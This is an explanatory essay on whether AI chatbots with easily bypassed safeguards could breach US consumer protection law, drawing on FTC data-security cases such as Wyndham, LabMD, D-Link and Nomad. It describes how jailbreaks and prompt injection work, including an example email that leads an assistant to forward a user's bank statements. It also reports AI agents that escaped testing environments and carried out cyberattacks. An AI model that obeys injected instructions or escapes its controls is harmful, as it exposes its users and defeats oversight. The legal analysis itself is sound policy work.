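# Could Easily Jailbroken AI Models Count as Unreasonable Security Under Consumer Protection Law?

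## What a jailbreak is and what consumer protection law forbids

Companies that offer AI chatbots and assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account controls that should stop a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that a user gives a model to get it to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks take expert teams many hours of work, while others have spread on web forums as text that anyone can copy and paste.

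The question is whether a company breaks the law by selling a model whose safeguards are easy to bypass. In the United States, the argument rests mostly on consumer protection law, especially Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has long used that ban against companies with poor data security. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether the ban also covers weak safeguards on an AI model.

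### How safeguards work, and why they fail

A language model learns to write by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. After that stage it will continue almost any text, harmful or not. The developer then trains it further on sample requests paired with good answers, some of which are refusals. This refusal training changes what the model tends to do, but it mostly leaves in place whatever the model has learned about toxic chemicals or malicious code.

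Developers therefore add safeguards outside the model. An input filter, often a smaller model trained to sort acceptable text from forbidden text, checks the request before the main model answers it. An output filter checks the answer and can cut it off partway. Monitoring is slower. Automated systems and staff look across many conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal, and the company can then suspend an account or fix a vulnerability. Account controls, such as age checks, determine who gets access to what. A company that releases an open-weight model, meaning it publishes the model's trained parameters, gives up most of these safeguards because anyone can run the model without the filters and train it to stop refusing.

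Refusal training and filters both depend on examples, and no set of examples covers everything a person might type. Generally, a jailbreak is a request worded differently enough from those examples to get past the safeguards while keeping the same meaning. The model also has little information besides the text. A toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question, and a user who lies about who they are can make a harmful answer seem appropriate. Stricter safeguards would block more harmful requests but also refuse more legitimate ones.

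*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) explains why such flaws are harder to repair than ordinary software bugs. A programmer can usually fix a bug by rewriting the faulty lines and sending out a patch. A flaw in an AI model arises from the interaction of training data and training method, so there may be no faulty lines to rewrite. Repair can mean retraining the model, which may be expensive, may make it worse at ordinary tasks, and may not be feasible at all. Testers also cannot try every possible input. Musser and colleagues expected that developers would more often leave systems with known weaknesses online and try to limit the damage.

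They also pointed to deep uncertainty about what counts as an attack. Their example is a person whose sunglasses make facial recognition harder, which could be an attack or just behavior the system's designers should expect. The report grew out of a workshop in July 2022, before ChatGPT, and deals more with image recognition than with chatbots. Companies have since come to rely on filters and monitoring that they can update without retraining the main model, so "unpatchable" would now be too strong. Still, a jailbreak is seldom a single defect that a company either fixed or neglected to fix, so it fits poorly with legal ideas developed around missing patches and default passwords.

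Jailbreaks also differ in how widely they work. A narrow jailbreak works in a few cases, perhaps on one topic with one wording. A universal jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests, so its user doesn't need a new method for each one.

### Who jailbreaks the model, and who gets hurt

People use "jailbroken" for events that a court might treat quite differently. These events differ in whether the person who defeats the safeguards, the person harmed and the company's customer are the same person.

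Suppose a man jailbreaks a chatbot and has it write convincing messages that appear to come from a bank. A retired teacher answers one of them and loses her savings. The wrongdoer is the chatbot company's customer, but the victim has never used the chatbot or dealt with the company.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old, using an account with protections for teenagers, gets around a chatbot's refusal to recommend extreme diets and then follows the diet it produces. The safeguards were meant to protect the same teenager who bypassed them.

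In the last situation, called prompt injection, an outsider rather than the user manipulates the model, by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as a web page or an email, so that it acts against its own user. For example, a woman asks her AI assistant to summarise her inbox, and it forwards her bank statements to an unknown address because one of the emails contains instructions to do so. The weakness is related to jailbreaking, because the user's request and the outsider's text reach the model as one stream of words and the model may fail to keep them apart. Legally, though, this is close to an ordinary data breach, in which a company's product lets an intruder reach an innocent customer's data.

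### Unfair practices

Congress banned unfair practices in general terms because it believed any list of forbidden practices would soon go out of date. By 1964 the FTC was asking whether a practice injured consumers, whether it violated public policy and whether it was unethical, which gave the agency wide discretion. A 2003 FTC paper says the agency misused this power in the 1970s by in effect legislating against whatever it considered contrary to public policy, which alarmed Congress.

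The FTC (1980) responded with a policy statement, in a letter to two senators that all five commissioners signed. It dropped ethics as a separate ground and made consumer injury the centre of the inquiry, with three tests for when an injury counts. Congress put those tests into the statute in 1994, as 15 U.S.C. 45(n). Under the official text, govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the FTC may call a practice unfair only if:

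- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves; and
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC has to establish all three. Under the 1980 letter, "trivial or merely speculative" harms do not count as substantial injury. Substantial injury usually involves money. Unwarranted risks to health and safety can also qualify, but emotional harm ordinarily does not. A small harm to many people may be enough, and so may a significant risk of concrete harm. One of the letter's examples somewhat resembles the case of the teenager above, because the problem was who could get a dangerous product. In 1973 the FTC acted against Philip Morris for distributing free sample razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. The company settled, so the case shows what the FTC was willing to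 allege, but no court ruled on whether the claim was valid.

The FTC starts by assuming that consumers can avoid harm by choosing among products, and it steps in when a seller's conduct interferes with that choice, for instance by withholding critical information about how a product performs. In theory, consumers could hire experts to test everything before buying it, but the letter dismisses that as too expensive to expect of individuals. The woman with the poisoned inbox has a good claim that she could not have avoided her loss, since she had no way to see the trap. The claim is weak for an adult who is harmed after deliberately jailbreaking a chatbot, and the fifteen-year-old's is somewhere in between. The defrauded teacher's case raises a different question, which is whether someone who never used the product counts as one of the "consumers" in the statute.

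When the FTC weighs a product's benefits against its harms, it also considers the burdens a remedy would impose on the company and on society, including a restricted flow of information and weaker incentives to innovate. Every legitimate question that a stricter chatbot would refuse counts as one of these burdens. The FTC may consider public policy as evidence, but since 1994 it may not make policy the primary basis for finding a practice unfair, so it could not win a case mainly by arguing that chatbots should not discuss weapons.

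### Deceptive practices

The FTC (1983) set out its standard for deception in a separate policy statement, over the dissents of two commissioners. Deception also has three elements. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges this from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances or, if a company aims its product at a particular group, such as children, an ordinary member of that group. Third, the claim or omission must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect which products people buy or how they use them.

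The FTC does not have to show that anyone was deceived. It presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. Fine print may not correct a misleading headline. Sellers can generally use obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously.

Nothing on this list requires weighing costs against benefits. A company that advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers, when any teenager can defeat its safeguards in a minute, could be liable even if no competitor has done better, because the wrong is that the product doesn't match the claim. For the same reason, the FTC has little basis for such a case against a company that promises little. Omissions can count, but only where the missing information was needed to keep the claim, the sale or a reasonable expectation from misleading people.

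### State statutes and negligence

Neither the teacher nor the teenager's parents could sue under Section 5, so private victims like them have to turn to state law. The FTC's overview of its powers (2025) includes a chart of who may enforce the Act, and the columns for state authorities and private parties are empty.

Every state has its own consumer protection statute, and many borrow from Section 5. State attorneys general can sue under them. Many of the statutes also give individuals a private right of action, meaning they can sue over a violation themselves, though states differ on who can sue and whether they must have lost money or property.

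Some states define unfairness differently from the FTC. The lawyer Matthew Sawchak (2012) complained that courts in North Carolina, whose statute derives from Section 5, were deciding cases by a list of adjectives they could rarely explain. He urged them to adopt the federal requirement that the plaintiff could not reasonably have avoided the injury. Where courts have not adopted that requirement, a claim over weak safeguards might survive even if the user knowingly risked the harm, though nobody can predict the outcome with much confidence.

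Negligence is older and more general. It is a tort, a civil wrong that judges have defined case by case, and it requires no consumer relationship. Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give its four elements:

- the defendant owed a duty to act as a reasonably prudent person would in the circumstances;
- the defendant breached that duty by acting unreasonably;
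- the breach caused the harm; and
- the plaintiff did in fact suffer an injury.

One paper tallied the claims in 29 lawsuits against prominent generative AI companies. Negligence was one of only seven claims that appeared at least four times, and four of the other six concerned copyright. In one of the paper's examples, which closely resembles a jailbreak case, a plaintiff might argue that a developer failed to take reasonable precautions against its model giving harmful information to someone who then used it to hurt others. The paper notes that the frequency of a claim doesn't indicate its strength, and that courts had barely begun to apply these doctrines to generative AI when it was written.

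Under its unfairness authority, the FTC can act on injury that is merely likely, while a negligence plaintiff must normally have suffered harm already. But a successful plaintiff can collect compensatory damages and sometimes punitive damages, which is much more than the FTC can usually get from a company for a first violation.

### What the FTC can do

An FTC case normally begins with a nonpublic investigation. In consumer protection matters, the agency issues civil investigative demands, which can require documents, testimony and written answers. A company may ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel a demand, and the FTC may ask a court to enforce it.

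CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) that the FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating AI companies over risks to consumers. Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about recent safety incidents. CBS News noted in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the demands came amid mounting public concern about the risks of the most advanced AI models. The incidents in the September coverage involved AI agents that escaped testing environments and carried out cyberattacks, which is not jailbreaking. Opening an investigation also does not mean the FTC has accused any company of breaking the law.

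In an earlier blog post, from Lina Khan's time as chair, FTC staff wrote that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books" and that they could examine whether AI tools are prone to attacks that put personal data at risk. That wording fits prompt injection better than it fits a user jailbreaking a chatbot, and a staff blog post is not legally binding.

If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint. An administrative law judge hears the case, the commissioners decide any appeal, and the company can then go to a federal court of appeals. The FTC can instead ask a federal court directly for an injunction. A company that prefers to settle signs a consent order without admitting liability. The FTC then takes public comment on the order, usually for thirty days, before deciding whether to make it final. The order binds that company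 but is not a court ruling on what Section 5 requires of anyone else.

The FTC is weakest at recovering money. For years it went straight to federal court to get refunds for consumers. The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (Justia, 2021), a unanimous decision that overturned a $1.27 billion award against a payday lender. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes the route that remains for a first violation of Section 5. The FTC must win an administrative order, then bring a second case in federal court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". This is hard to prove about a company whose safeguards were merely poor. Congress had a bill before it in 2021 to restore the old power, but in July 2025 the FTC still listed only injunctions under the provision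 it had used to get refunds.

Civil penalties are also unavailable for an ordinary first violation. The FTC can seek them when a company breaks an FTC order that already binds it, or knowingly breaks a formal FTC rule. eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) sets the maximum at $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knowingly does what the agency has condemned in an order against someone else, but only if the earlier case was litigated to a decision, not settled by consent order. So if one AI developer settled over weak safeguards, its competitors would be on notice but would still face no civil penalty for continuing as before.

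### Four positions

Some argue that selling a model whose safeguards almost anyone can defeat is an unfair practice, just as careless data security is. Opponents reply that the person who jailbreaks the model does the harm, and that no developer can prevent every jailbreak. A narrower proposal is to pursue companies for deception when they claim more safety than they deliver, without judging the quality of the safeguards themselves. Others want legislators or regulators to write specific rules for AI safeguards instead of relying on general consumer law.

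## What reasonable security has meant in Federal Trade Commission cases

In 2005 the FTC began bringing cases against companies that had left customers' data open to hackers. It has mostly worked case by case instead of writing a general rule. It requires reasonable security, meaning the level of protection against foreseeable attacks that the law expects, given the risks and the cost of the defences. Nearly all the companies settled. In October 2015 the law firm Simpson Thacher (2015) named only two exceptions, the hotel company Wyndham and the medical laboratory LabMD. The router and camera maker D-Link also fought the FTC in court in 2017. Much of what judges have said about security under Section 5 comes from these three disputes, so any argument about jailbreaks has to start with them.

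### Wyndham: three breaches and missing firewalls

Wyndham licensed its name to about ninety independently owned hotels and ran a network that connected their computers to its data centre. The facts in the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) are the FTC's allegations, which the court had to assume were true because Wyndham appealed before any trial.

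In April 2008 hackers broke into a Phoenix hotel's network and guessed usernames and passwords until they got into an administrator account on Wyndham's own network. They took unencrypted details of more than 500,000 accounts and sent them to an internet domain in Russia. In March 2009 hackers returned and copied the card details of about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. Wyndham noticed two months later, after customers complained of fraudulent charges, and then found the same malicious software that the first intruders had used. In late 2009 hackers took the details of about 69,000 more people, and Wyndham learned of the breach from a credit card company. The FTC said the three breaches affected more than 619,000 consumers and led to at least $10.6 million in fraud.

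The FTC alleged basic security failings. At least one hotel's system accepted "micros", the name of the company that made the software, as both username and password. Another hotel connected to the network with an operating system that had not received a security update in more than three years. Wyndham had no firewall at critical points and let hotels store card numbers in readable text, but its website told customers that it followed "industry standard practices" and used encryption and firewalls.

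On appeal, Wyndham argued that the FTC's power over unfair practices did not cover cybersecurity. It warned that the FTC would next regulate the locks on hotel room doors and sue supermarkets that were sloppy about banana peels. Judge Ambro replied that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if it left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell. Wyndham also argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals have victimised the business itself. The Third Circuit could think of no reason or authority for that principle. Borrowing from negligence law, it said that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even when someone else, including a criminal, was the more direct cause.

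Wyndham then argued that Congress would not have passed narrower statutes giving the FTC data-security powers over credit reports, financial institutions and children's websites if the agency already had a general power. The court answered that those laws ordered the FTC to write rules, or made its job easier, so Congress had good reason to pass them even if the FTC already had that power.

The judges also linked unfairness to deception when they applied the test of whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury. The FTC argued that guests couldn't have known to book elsewhere because Wyndham's privacy policy had misled them. The court found this plausible, but left open whether guests could have protected themselves if Wyndham had promised nothing.

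Wyndham's other argument was about fair notice, the constitutional principle that the government may not punish people under a law too vague for them to know what it forbids. The company said it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security measures the FTC required. Courts had applied that strict standard when they deferred to an agency's reading of a law, because an agency's views are harder to predict than a judge's. But Wyndham had repeatedly insisted that no FTC interpretation deserved deference. The court therefore interpreted the statute itself and held that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant. The Supreme Court ended most deference of this kind in 2024, so the less strict standard is probably now the usual one.

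The court found that the statute gave enough notice because its three tests amount to a cost-benefit analysis. The analysis weighs the probability and expected size of the harms that consumers cannot reasonably avoid at a given level of security against what stronger security would cost them. The court did not work through any numbers, but suppose a hotel chain faces a 10 percent chance each year of a breach that would cost its guests $10 million, and a firewall that adds $200,000 a year to room prices would cut the chance to 2 percent. The firewall would save guests an expected $800,000 a year, so going without it would be hard to defend. A second product at the same price that cut the chance from 2 percent to 1 percent would save an expected $100,000 a year, so the chain could reasonably do without it.

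The Third Circuit acknowledged that some cases would be borderline but did not think this was one. The FTC had accused Wyndham of using no firewall at critical points, leaving some files unencrypted, and never requiring some users to change factory-set passwords, rather than just using weak firewalls or weak encryption. After the second breach, the court wrote, it should have been "painfully clear" that a court could find such conduct unlawful.

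Still, the judges left open whether Wyndham's security was in fact unfair, and the company settled in December 2015. The decision is strong authority that the FTC can bring a case over poor security, and that a company with almost no defences can't claim it lacked fair notice. It is weaker authority against a company that built defences but had them breached.

### LabMD: a duty borrowed from negligence and an order too vague to enforce

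LabMD tested patients' samples for cancer on behalf of their doctors. In about 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's work computer, against company policy. The manager had set the program to share a documents folder. For about ten months in 2007 and 2008, anyone on the file-sharing network, which had two to five million people logged in at a time, could download a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people.

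A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file in February 2008. It then tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading across file-sharing networks. LabMD refused and removed LimeWire. In 2009 Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the FTC.

The FTC issued a complaint against LabMD in 2013. Its administrative law judge dismissed the complaint because the agency had not shown that LabMD's security had caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury. The commissioners reversed him in 2016. They held that the disclosure of the file was itself a privacy harm, and that its mere exposure on LimeWire was likely to cause substantial injury. They ordered LabMD, which had already stopped operating, to set up a comprehensive security programme.

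In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order without resolving the dispute about injury. The judges thought the FTC had to prove more than the statute's three tests, a question the Third Circuit had left open. A practice must also be unfair under a well-established legal standard found in the Constitution, a statute or the common law. The FTC had not named its standard, but the judges thought it was obviously relying on negligence.

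If later courts follow that reasoning, the FTC would have to show both that consumers were harmed and that the company was careless towards an interest the law already protects. They may not follow it, because the judges then assumed, for the sake of argument, that LabMD had been negligent and that its negligence was unfair. A court that disagreed with the reasoning could treat it as a comment that the result did not depend on.

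The Eleventh Circuit did clearly decide that the order was too vague to enforce. The order required LabMD to maintain a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, but it did not prohibit any specific conduct. The court imagined the FTC complaining to a judge that the programme lacked some measure. LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable programme doesn't need the measure, and an equally qualified FTC expert would testify that it does. The judge would have no basis in the order for deciding which expert was right. If the judge required the measure anyway and it proved inadequate, the FTC could return to ask for another, and then another, until the judge was more or less running the company.

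The judges suggested that if the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, they might have accepted an order requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. So the agency can still act against poor security in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but it has to identify specifically what a company did wrong. The ruling matters outside those states too, because a company can challenge an FTC administrative order in any circuit where it does business. An order telling an AI company to keep its safeguards "reasonable" would be open to the same challenge.

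### D-Link: known flaws but no known victim

In January 2017 the FTC sued D-Link over home routers and internet-connected cameras. It alleged that some products had login details written permanently into their software, that D-Link had not kept its private key for validating software updates secret, and that it had not used free software, available since 2008, to protect customers' logins on its mobile app. D-Link had advertised "the latest wireless security features". The FTC brought one count of unfairness and five of deception.

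In *Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems, Inc.*, Judge James Donato of the Northern District of California dismissed the unfairness count in September 2017. He accepted that the FTC had authority over data security and could sue without first writing rules, but he objected to its claim of injury. The FTC said that attackers could easily get into the devices and then obtain tax returns or other sensitive files. It did not identify any customer who had lost money or data, or any camera that a stranger had broken into. Donato called this "a mere possibility of injury at best". He found the lack of examples striking because the FTC said it had investigated thoroughly and because the flaws had existed since 2011.

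Perkins Coie's *4 Takeaways from FTC v. D-Link Systems* (2017) concluded that the FTC would struggle to prove substantial injury without evidence that someone had misused data. That seems a fair prediction, though one district judge's ruling does not bind others. It also fits poorly with the statute, which covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, and with the commissioners' view in LabMD that exposure could be enough. No appeals court settled the point in any of these three cases.

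Donato also suggested a stronger argument for the FTC. Buying a device that is not reasonably secure, "let alone as secure as advertised", could itself come close to a substantial injury when many people have done so. On this theory, the customers' loss is the money they paid for security they did not get, even if no one hacks their devices. The FTC could not use this argument because it had deliberately kept its unfairness count separate from D-Link's advertising.

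Three of the five deception counts survived. Because the deception claims resembled fraud, the Northern District of California required the FTC to specify which statements were false, why, and when D-Link made them. The FTC had done so for D-Link's published security policy, among other materials. The policy ended with a disclaimer leaving readers to judge whether its information was suitable, but Judge Donato said such a disclaimer does not automatically protect a misleading statement. One of the failed counts relied partly on a camera brochure with the word "SECURITY" in a corner. He thought no reasonable customer would take this as a promise about hackers, since the product was a home security camera.

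The FTC later read such claims more broadly. In its complaint against Ring, which makes home cameras and video doorbells, the FTC (2023) argued that customers understood the company's security claims to include digital security, because a hacked camera creates the danger people buy it to prevent.

Donato gave the FTC a month to rewrite its unfairness claim. When the case settled in July 2019, the FTC described it as a case about misrepresentations.

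### The failings that recur

The settled cases are more numerous and often more detailed, though no court tested the facts alleged in them. The same few mistakes appear repeatedly.

Many of the companies knew about a problem and did little about it. Router maker ASUS heard repeatedly about flaws in its products and was slow to get fixes to customers, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Settles with Computer Hardware Provider Over Allegedly Flawed Router and Cloud*. The FTC also said that the routers' update tool often showed the software as up to date when an important security update was available. In February 2014, hackers used readily available tools to get into the storage devices that more than 12,900 customers had plugged into their routers.

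Attackers targeted Ring's customers with credential stuffing, which means trying passwords stolen from one website on accounts at another. Ring had experienced several such attacks in 2017 and 2018, but the FTC alleged that it waited until 2019 to introduce common defences such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, and then did so carelessly. Hackers got into the accounts of about 55,000 customers in the United States. The attacks kept succeeding until December 2019, when news reports described what the intruders were doing, according to Good Morning America's account of the complaint. Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against Home Security Camera Company Ring* also lists strong password requirements, warnings about suspicious logins and limits on how fast anyone could try passwords among the missing defences.

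In other cases the company had not tested its product properly. TRENDnet sold cameras for home security and baby monitoring and described them as "secure". The FTC alleged that the company had failed to design and test the software with reasonable care, including the setting that controlled whether a camera required a password. Anyone with the internet address of an affected camera could watch its live video. After a hacker publicised the flaw in January 2012, people posted links to live pictures from nearly 700 cameras, some showing babies asleep in their cribs.

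The most expensive failure of testing happened at Illusory Systems, which traded as Nomad and ran a "token bridge", a service for moving digital assets from one blockchain to another. The FTC described the failure in its complaint, *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc.*, which it published with a proposed settlement in December 2025. In June 2022, Nomad updated the code that checked whether transfer requests were genuine. Its tests mostly confirmed that the code accepted valid requests. Nobody properly checked whether it rejected invalid ones, and after the update it accepted almost any request it had not already processed. Hackers discovered this on August 1. As word of the method spread, hundreds of nearly identical requests emptied the bridge of about $186 million within hours. Some of the people who took assets returned them, but users still lost more than $100 million.

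Months earlier, an engineer had warned Nomad's chief executive that the rush to release code had already let one serious vulnerability into the live product. A possible business partner had also cautioned the company that upgrades were inherently risky. Yet Nomad advertised itself as "security-first", and its social media account quoted the chief executive as saying "We're secure... period".

Weak default settings are the simplest failing to understand. Every ASUS router came with the username "admin" and the password "admin", and customers could keep them. When a customer turned on one of the router's storage services, the FTC said, the default settings let anyone on the internet read everything on the device. Some D-Link camera software used "guest" for both username and password. An attacker needs no skill to exploit a default like that, and the company could have changed it before selling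 the product.

Finally, some companies had no good way to notice an attack or stop it. TRENDnet had no process for tracking reports of security flaws, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Settles Action Against Seller of Internet Cameras for Failure to Protect*. Nomad first heard of the theft from a social media user, and its lead engineers initially debated whether the screenshots were fake. It had no emergency switch to shut down the bridge, though it had written on a marketing page that it was absurd to let $100 million leave in one transaction without any such mechanism. During the attack it depended on an engineer on a plane who was sending snippets of code to a colleague by chat, and the bridge was empty by the time they closed it.

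In 2024 the FTC accused Verkada, which sells security cameras to businesses, of lax security that let a hacker watch live footage from about 150,000 cameras, including ones in psychiatric hospitals. In 2025 it accused the web-hosting company GoDaddy of failing to keep track of software updates and monitor its systems adequately. The FTC linked these failures to several breaches between 2019 and 2022.

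The FTC has repeatedly said that the missing defence was cheap and well known. TRENDnet sent customers' login details over the internet in readable text when free software could have protected them. The FTC said Nomad could have prevented or reduced its losses through "readily available and relatively low-cost measures". This pattern partly reflects which cases the agency chooses, since a cheap defence makes the cost-benefit test easy to meet. The settlements therefore give little guidance on how much a company must spend when no cheap defence exists, which is one of the disputed points about jailbreaks.

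### What the orders require

The FTC's orders look much alike, whatever the company did wrong. TRENDnet agreed to stop misrepresenting the security of its cameras, set up a comprehensive security programme and have an outside assessor examine it every two years for twenty years. It also had to tell customers about the flaw and give them two years of free technical support. The FTC (2014) approved the final order in February. ASUS accepted twenty years of independent audits and a duty to notify customers about security updates. Wyndham's obligations also last twenty years. The FTC explained that Wyndham must have an annual audit against the payment card industry's security standard, and that it counts as complying with the main part of the order if it obtains the necessary certifications.

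The D-Link settlement came a year after the Eleventh Circuit's decision, and its requirements are more concrete. The company must anticipate how an attacker might get into a product, test for vulnerabilities before release, watch for flaws afterwards, send updates automatically and accept reports from security researchers. An assessor examines the programme every two years for ten years and must cite specific evidence rather than rely solely on what managers say. A judge could much more easily tell whether D-Link had tested a camera before selling it than whether its programme was "reasonably designed".

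D-Link can also satisfy the programme requirement by being certified under an international standard for secure product development. The law firm WSGR noted that the FTC had not used that standard in a settlement before, and took its use as a sign that the agency would consider accepted industry standards. With such a provision, the company knows exactly what will be enough, but this only works if engineers have already agreed on a standard.

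More recent orders vary in length and contents. According to Inside Privacy, a December 2025 settlement with a company called Illuminate included outside assessments, a yearly certification from the chief information security officer and a duty to report security incidents to the FTC. That order would last ten years, less than many other recent orders.

Money plays a smaller part. The Supreme Court's AMG decision limits the refunds the FTC can force from a company, but a company can still agree to pay. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete certain recordings and any algorithms it had developed from them, in a settlement that also covered employees' access to customers' private videos. The FTC later sent Ring customers more than $5.6 million in 117,044 payments, or about $48 each. Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025) reports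 that Nomad agreed to return money to customers affected by the hack. Verkada accepted a security programme for its alleged security failings, and its $2.95 million penalty was for marketing emails that allegedly broke a separate law on spam.

### Whether settlements amount to law

A consent order is neither an admission nor a court ruling, so its weight as precedent is open to dispute. Nomad neither admitted nor denied the allegations. D-Link emphasised, in a statement quoted by TechTarget, that its order did not find it liable. A company may sign only because fighting would cost more than complying. LabMD fought for almost five years after the FTC's complaint and went out of business well before it won.

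A rule is also hard to extract from the documents. The FTC usually lists several failings and alleges that, "taken together", they were unreasonable. The Wyndham complaint, for example, doesn't show whether the FTC would have sued over the missing firewalls alone. The orders are even less informative, since they describe what the company must do in future. An order to test every product before release doesn't establish that selling an untested product is always illegal.

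Legal scholars disagree about whether the FTC's settlements amount to a kind of common law. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the settlements work much like a body of court decisions. Companies' lawyers study them for guidance, and the settlements have gradually established a fairly consistent set of expectations that goes well beyond holding companies to their own promises. Justin Hurwitz replied in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016) that the settlements lack what makes common law legitimate. Courts develop common law by resolving disputes that other people bring to them and giving reasons that later courts can test. The FTC instead chooses whom to pursue, drafts the allegations and negotiates the outcome, usually without a judge ruling on its legal theory.

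The Third Circuit agreed with Wyndham that consent orders, in which companies admit no liability and accept requirements for their future conduct, were "of little use" for working out what Section 5 requires. But it thought the complaints were useful. The commissioners have to vote before issuing a complaint, so a company can learn from it which practices they believe fail the cost-benefit test, and that it might face a complaint itself if its practices are similar. The court compared the allegations against Wyndham with those in a 2006 complaint against the payment processor CardSystems Solutions and found that they closely matched on all five points. The judges wondered whether a hotel company in 2008 would have known to read such documents, and the FTC's lawyer answered that a careful general counsel pays attention to what the agency is doing.

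Solove and Hartzog are probably right about how companies behave. But Hurwitz's objection matters more when a company refuses to settle, because the FTC's past settlements don't bind a judge. The FTC had reached settlements with TRENDnet and ASUS over insecure cameras and routers, but when it brought a similar unfairness claim against D-Link in court, the claim failed at the first stage. The earlier cases were stronger in one respect, because strangers had watched the camera feeds and opened users' files.

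### How far the cases go beyond personal data

The early cases were about information that a company held on its own computers, such as Wyndham's card numbers or LabMD's test codes. With TRENDnet, the FTC moved to flaws in a product a company had sold, and it called the case its first action against the seller of an everyday product connected to the internet. The FTC alleged an unfair practice as well as deception, so it was not relying only on the word "secure" on the packaging. The injury was still a familiar one, since strangers could look into people's homes.

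The Nomad complaint goes further. Nobody stole personal data, and the FTC's unfairness count concerns a failure to use "reasonable and appropriate software development practices". If a court accepted the FTC's theory, a company could break the law by releasing software that it had not tested against foreseeable misuse, whatever kind of loss followed. No court considered the theory in this case because Nomad settled. The general approach has survived changes of party. The TRENDnet and ASUS cases date from Edith Ramirez's time as chair under President Obama, and the Nomad complaint came from a commission led by Andrew Ferguson, a Republican.

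The injuries in all these cases were still traditional. People lost money, or strangers saw their private information or watched them at home. The people harmed were customers or, in LabMD's case, patients whose doctors had sent it samples. None of the cases involved a product that gave dangerous information to its user, or a customer who used a product to hurt an outsider. The Nomad attack comes closest to the way a jailbreak works, because the thieves sent requests that the bridge should have refused, and others then copied the method. But the money they took belonged to Nomad's other users, who had done nothing to defeat its security.

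## The case that easily jailbroken models are an unfair security practice

A jailbreak posted on a web forum works for anyone who copies it, as did the exploit that emptied Nomad's cryptocurrency bridge. Proponents therefore argue that selling a chatbot whose safeguards anyone can bypass is as careless as selling a baby monitor with a faulty password setting, and that the FTC can call both practices unfair.

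### The argument step by step

The argument is strongest on facts like the following, which are invented.

Suppose that in March someone posts a paragraph on a public forum that jailbreaks a company's chatbot. Anyone who pastes it above a request can get the chatbot to write fake messages from the recipient's bank, which its safeguards should prevent. Thousands of people read the post, and a security researcher emails a copy to the company, whose own safety report already lists fraud among the risks of its models. A competitor uses a filter that stops this jailbreak and most reworded versions of it, and will license the filter cheaply. In June the company releases a new model without any such filter, and the jailbreak still works. By autumn hundreds of people have lost money to messages that the chatbot wrote.

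The company cannot claim to be surprised by a public jailbreak. In Wyndham, the Third Circuit thought the hotel company should have seen its legal risk clearly by the second breach at the latest. A post that anyone can find with a web search, and that a researcher has sent to the company, is a similar warning.

A jailbreak that takes little skill makes harm more probable, which counts against the company in the Third Circuit's cost-benefit test. Many more dishonest people will use a trick they can copy and paste than one that takes experts several weeks. So the argument doesn't apply to a company whose model only a determined team of specialists can jailbreak.

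The Third Circuit refused to excuse a business for a harm it could have foreseen just because a criminal was the more direct cause. The company here will argue that a criminal wrote the request, sent the message and took the money, but it had listed fraud among its own risks.

The competitor's filter is probably the FTC's most valuable evidence. Without it, the agency would have to persuade a judge that a better defence was possible while the company's engineers testified that it wasn't. The filter also lets the agency show what a better defence costs and that customers put up with whatever legitimate requests it refuses.

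Finally, Section 5 forbids practices, so the FTC has to identify something the company did. Releasing a new model in June with a known weakness and no filter is easier to describe as a practice than the weakness itself.

These facts still have to pass the statute's three tests. The first is substantial injury, and lost money is the most common kind. The second is whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury. The people who received the messages could hardly have protected themselves by choosing a different chatbot, since they had not chosen this one, although a court might doubt that they count as "consumers". The third test, whether benefits outweigh the injury, requires some calculation.

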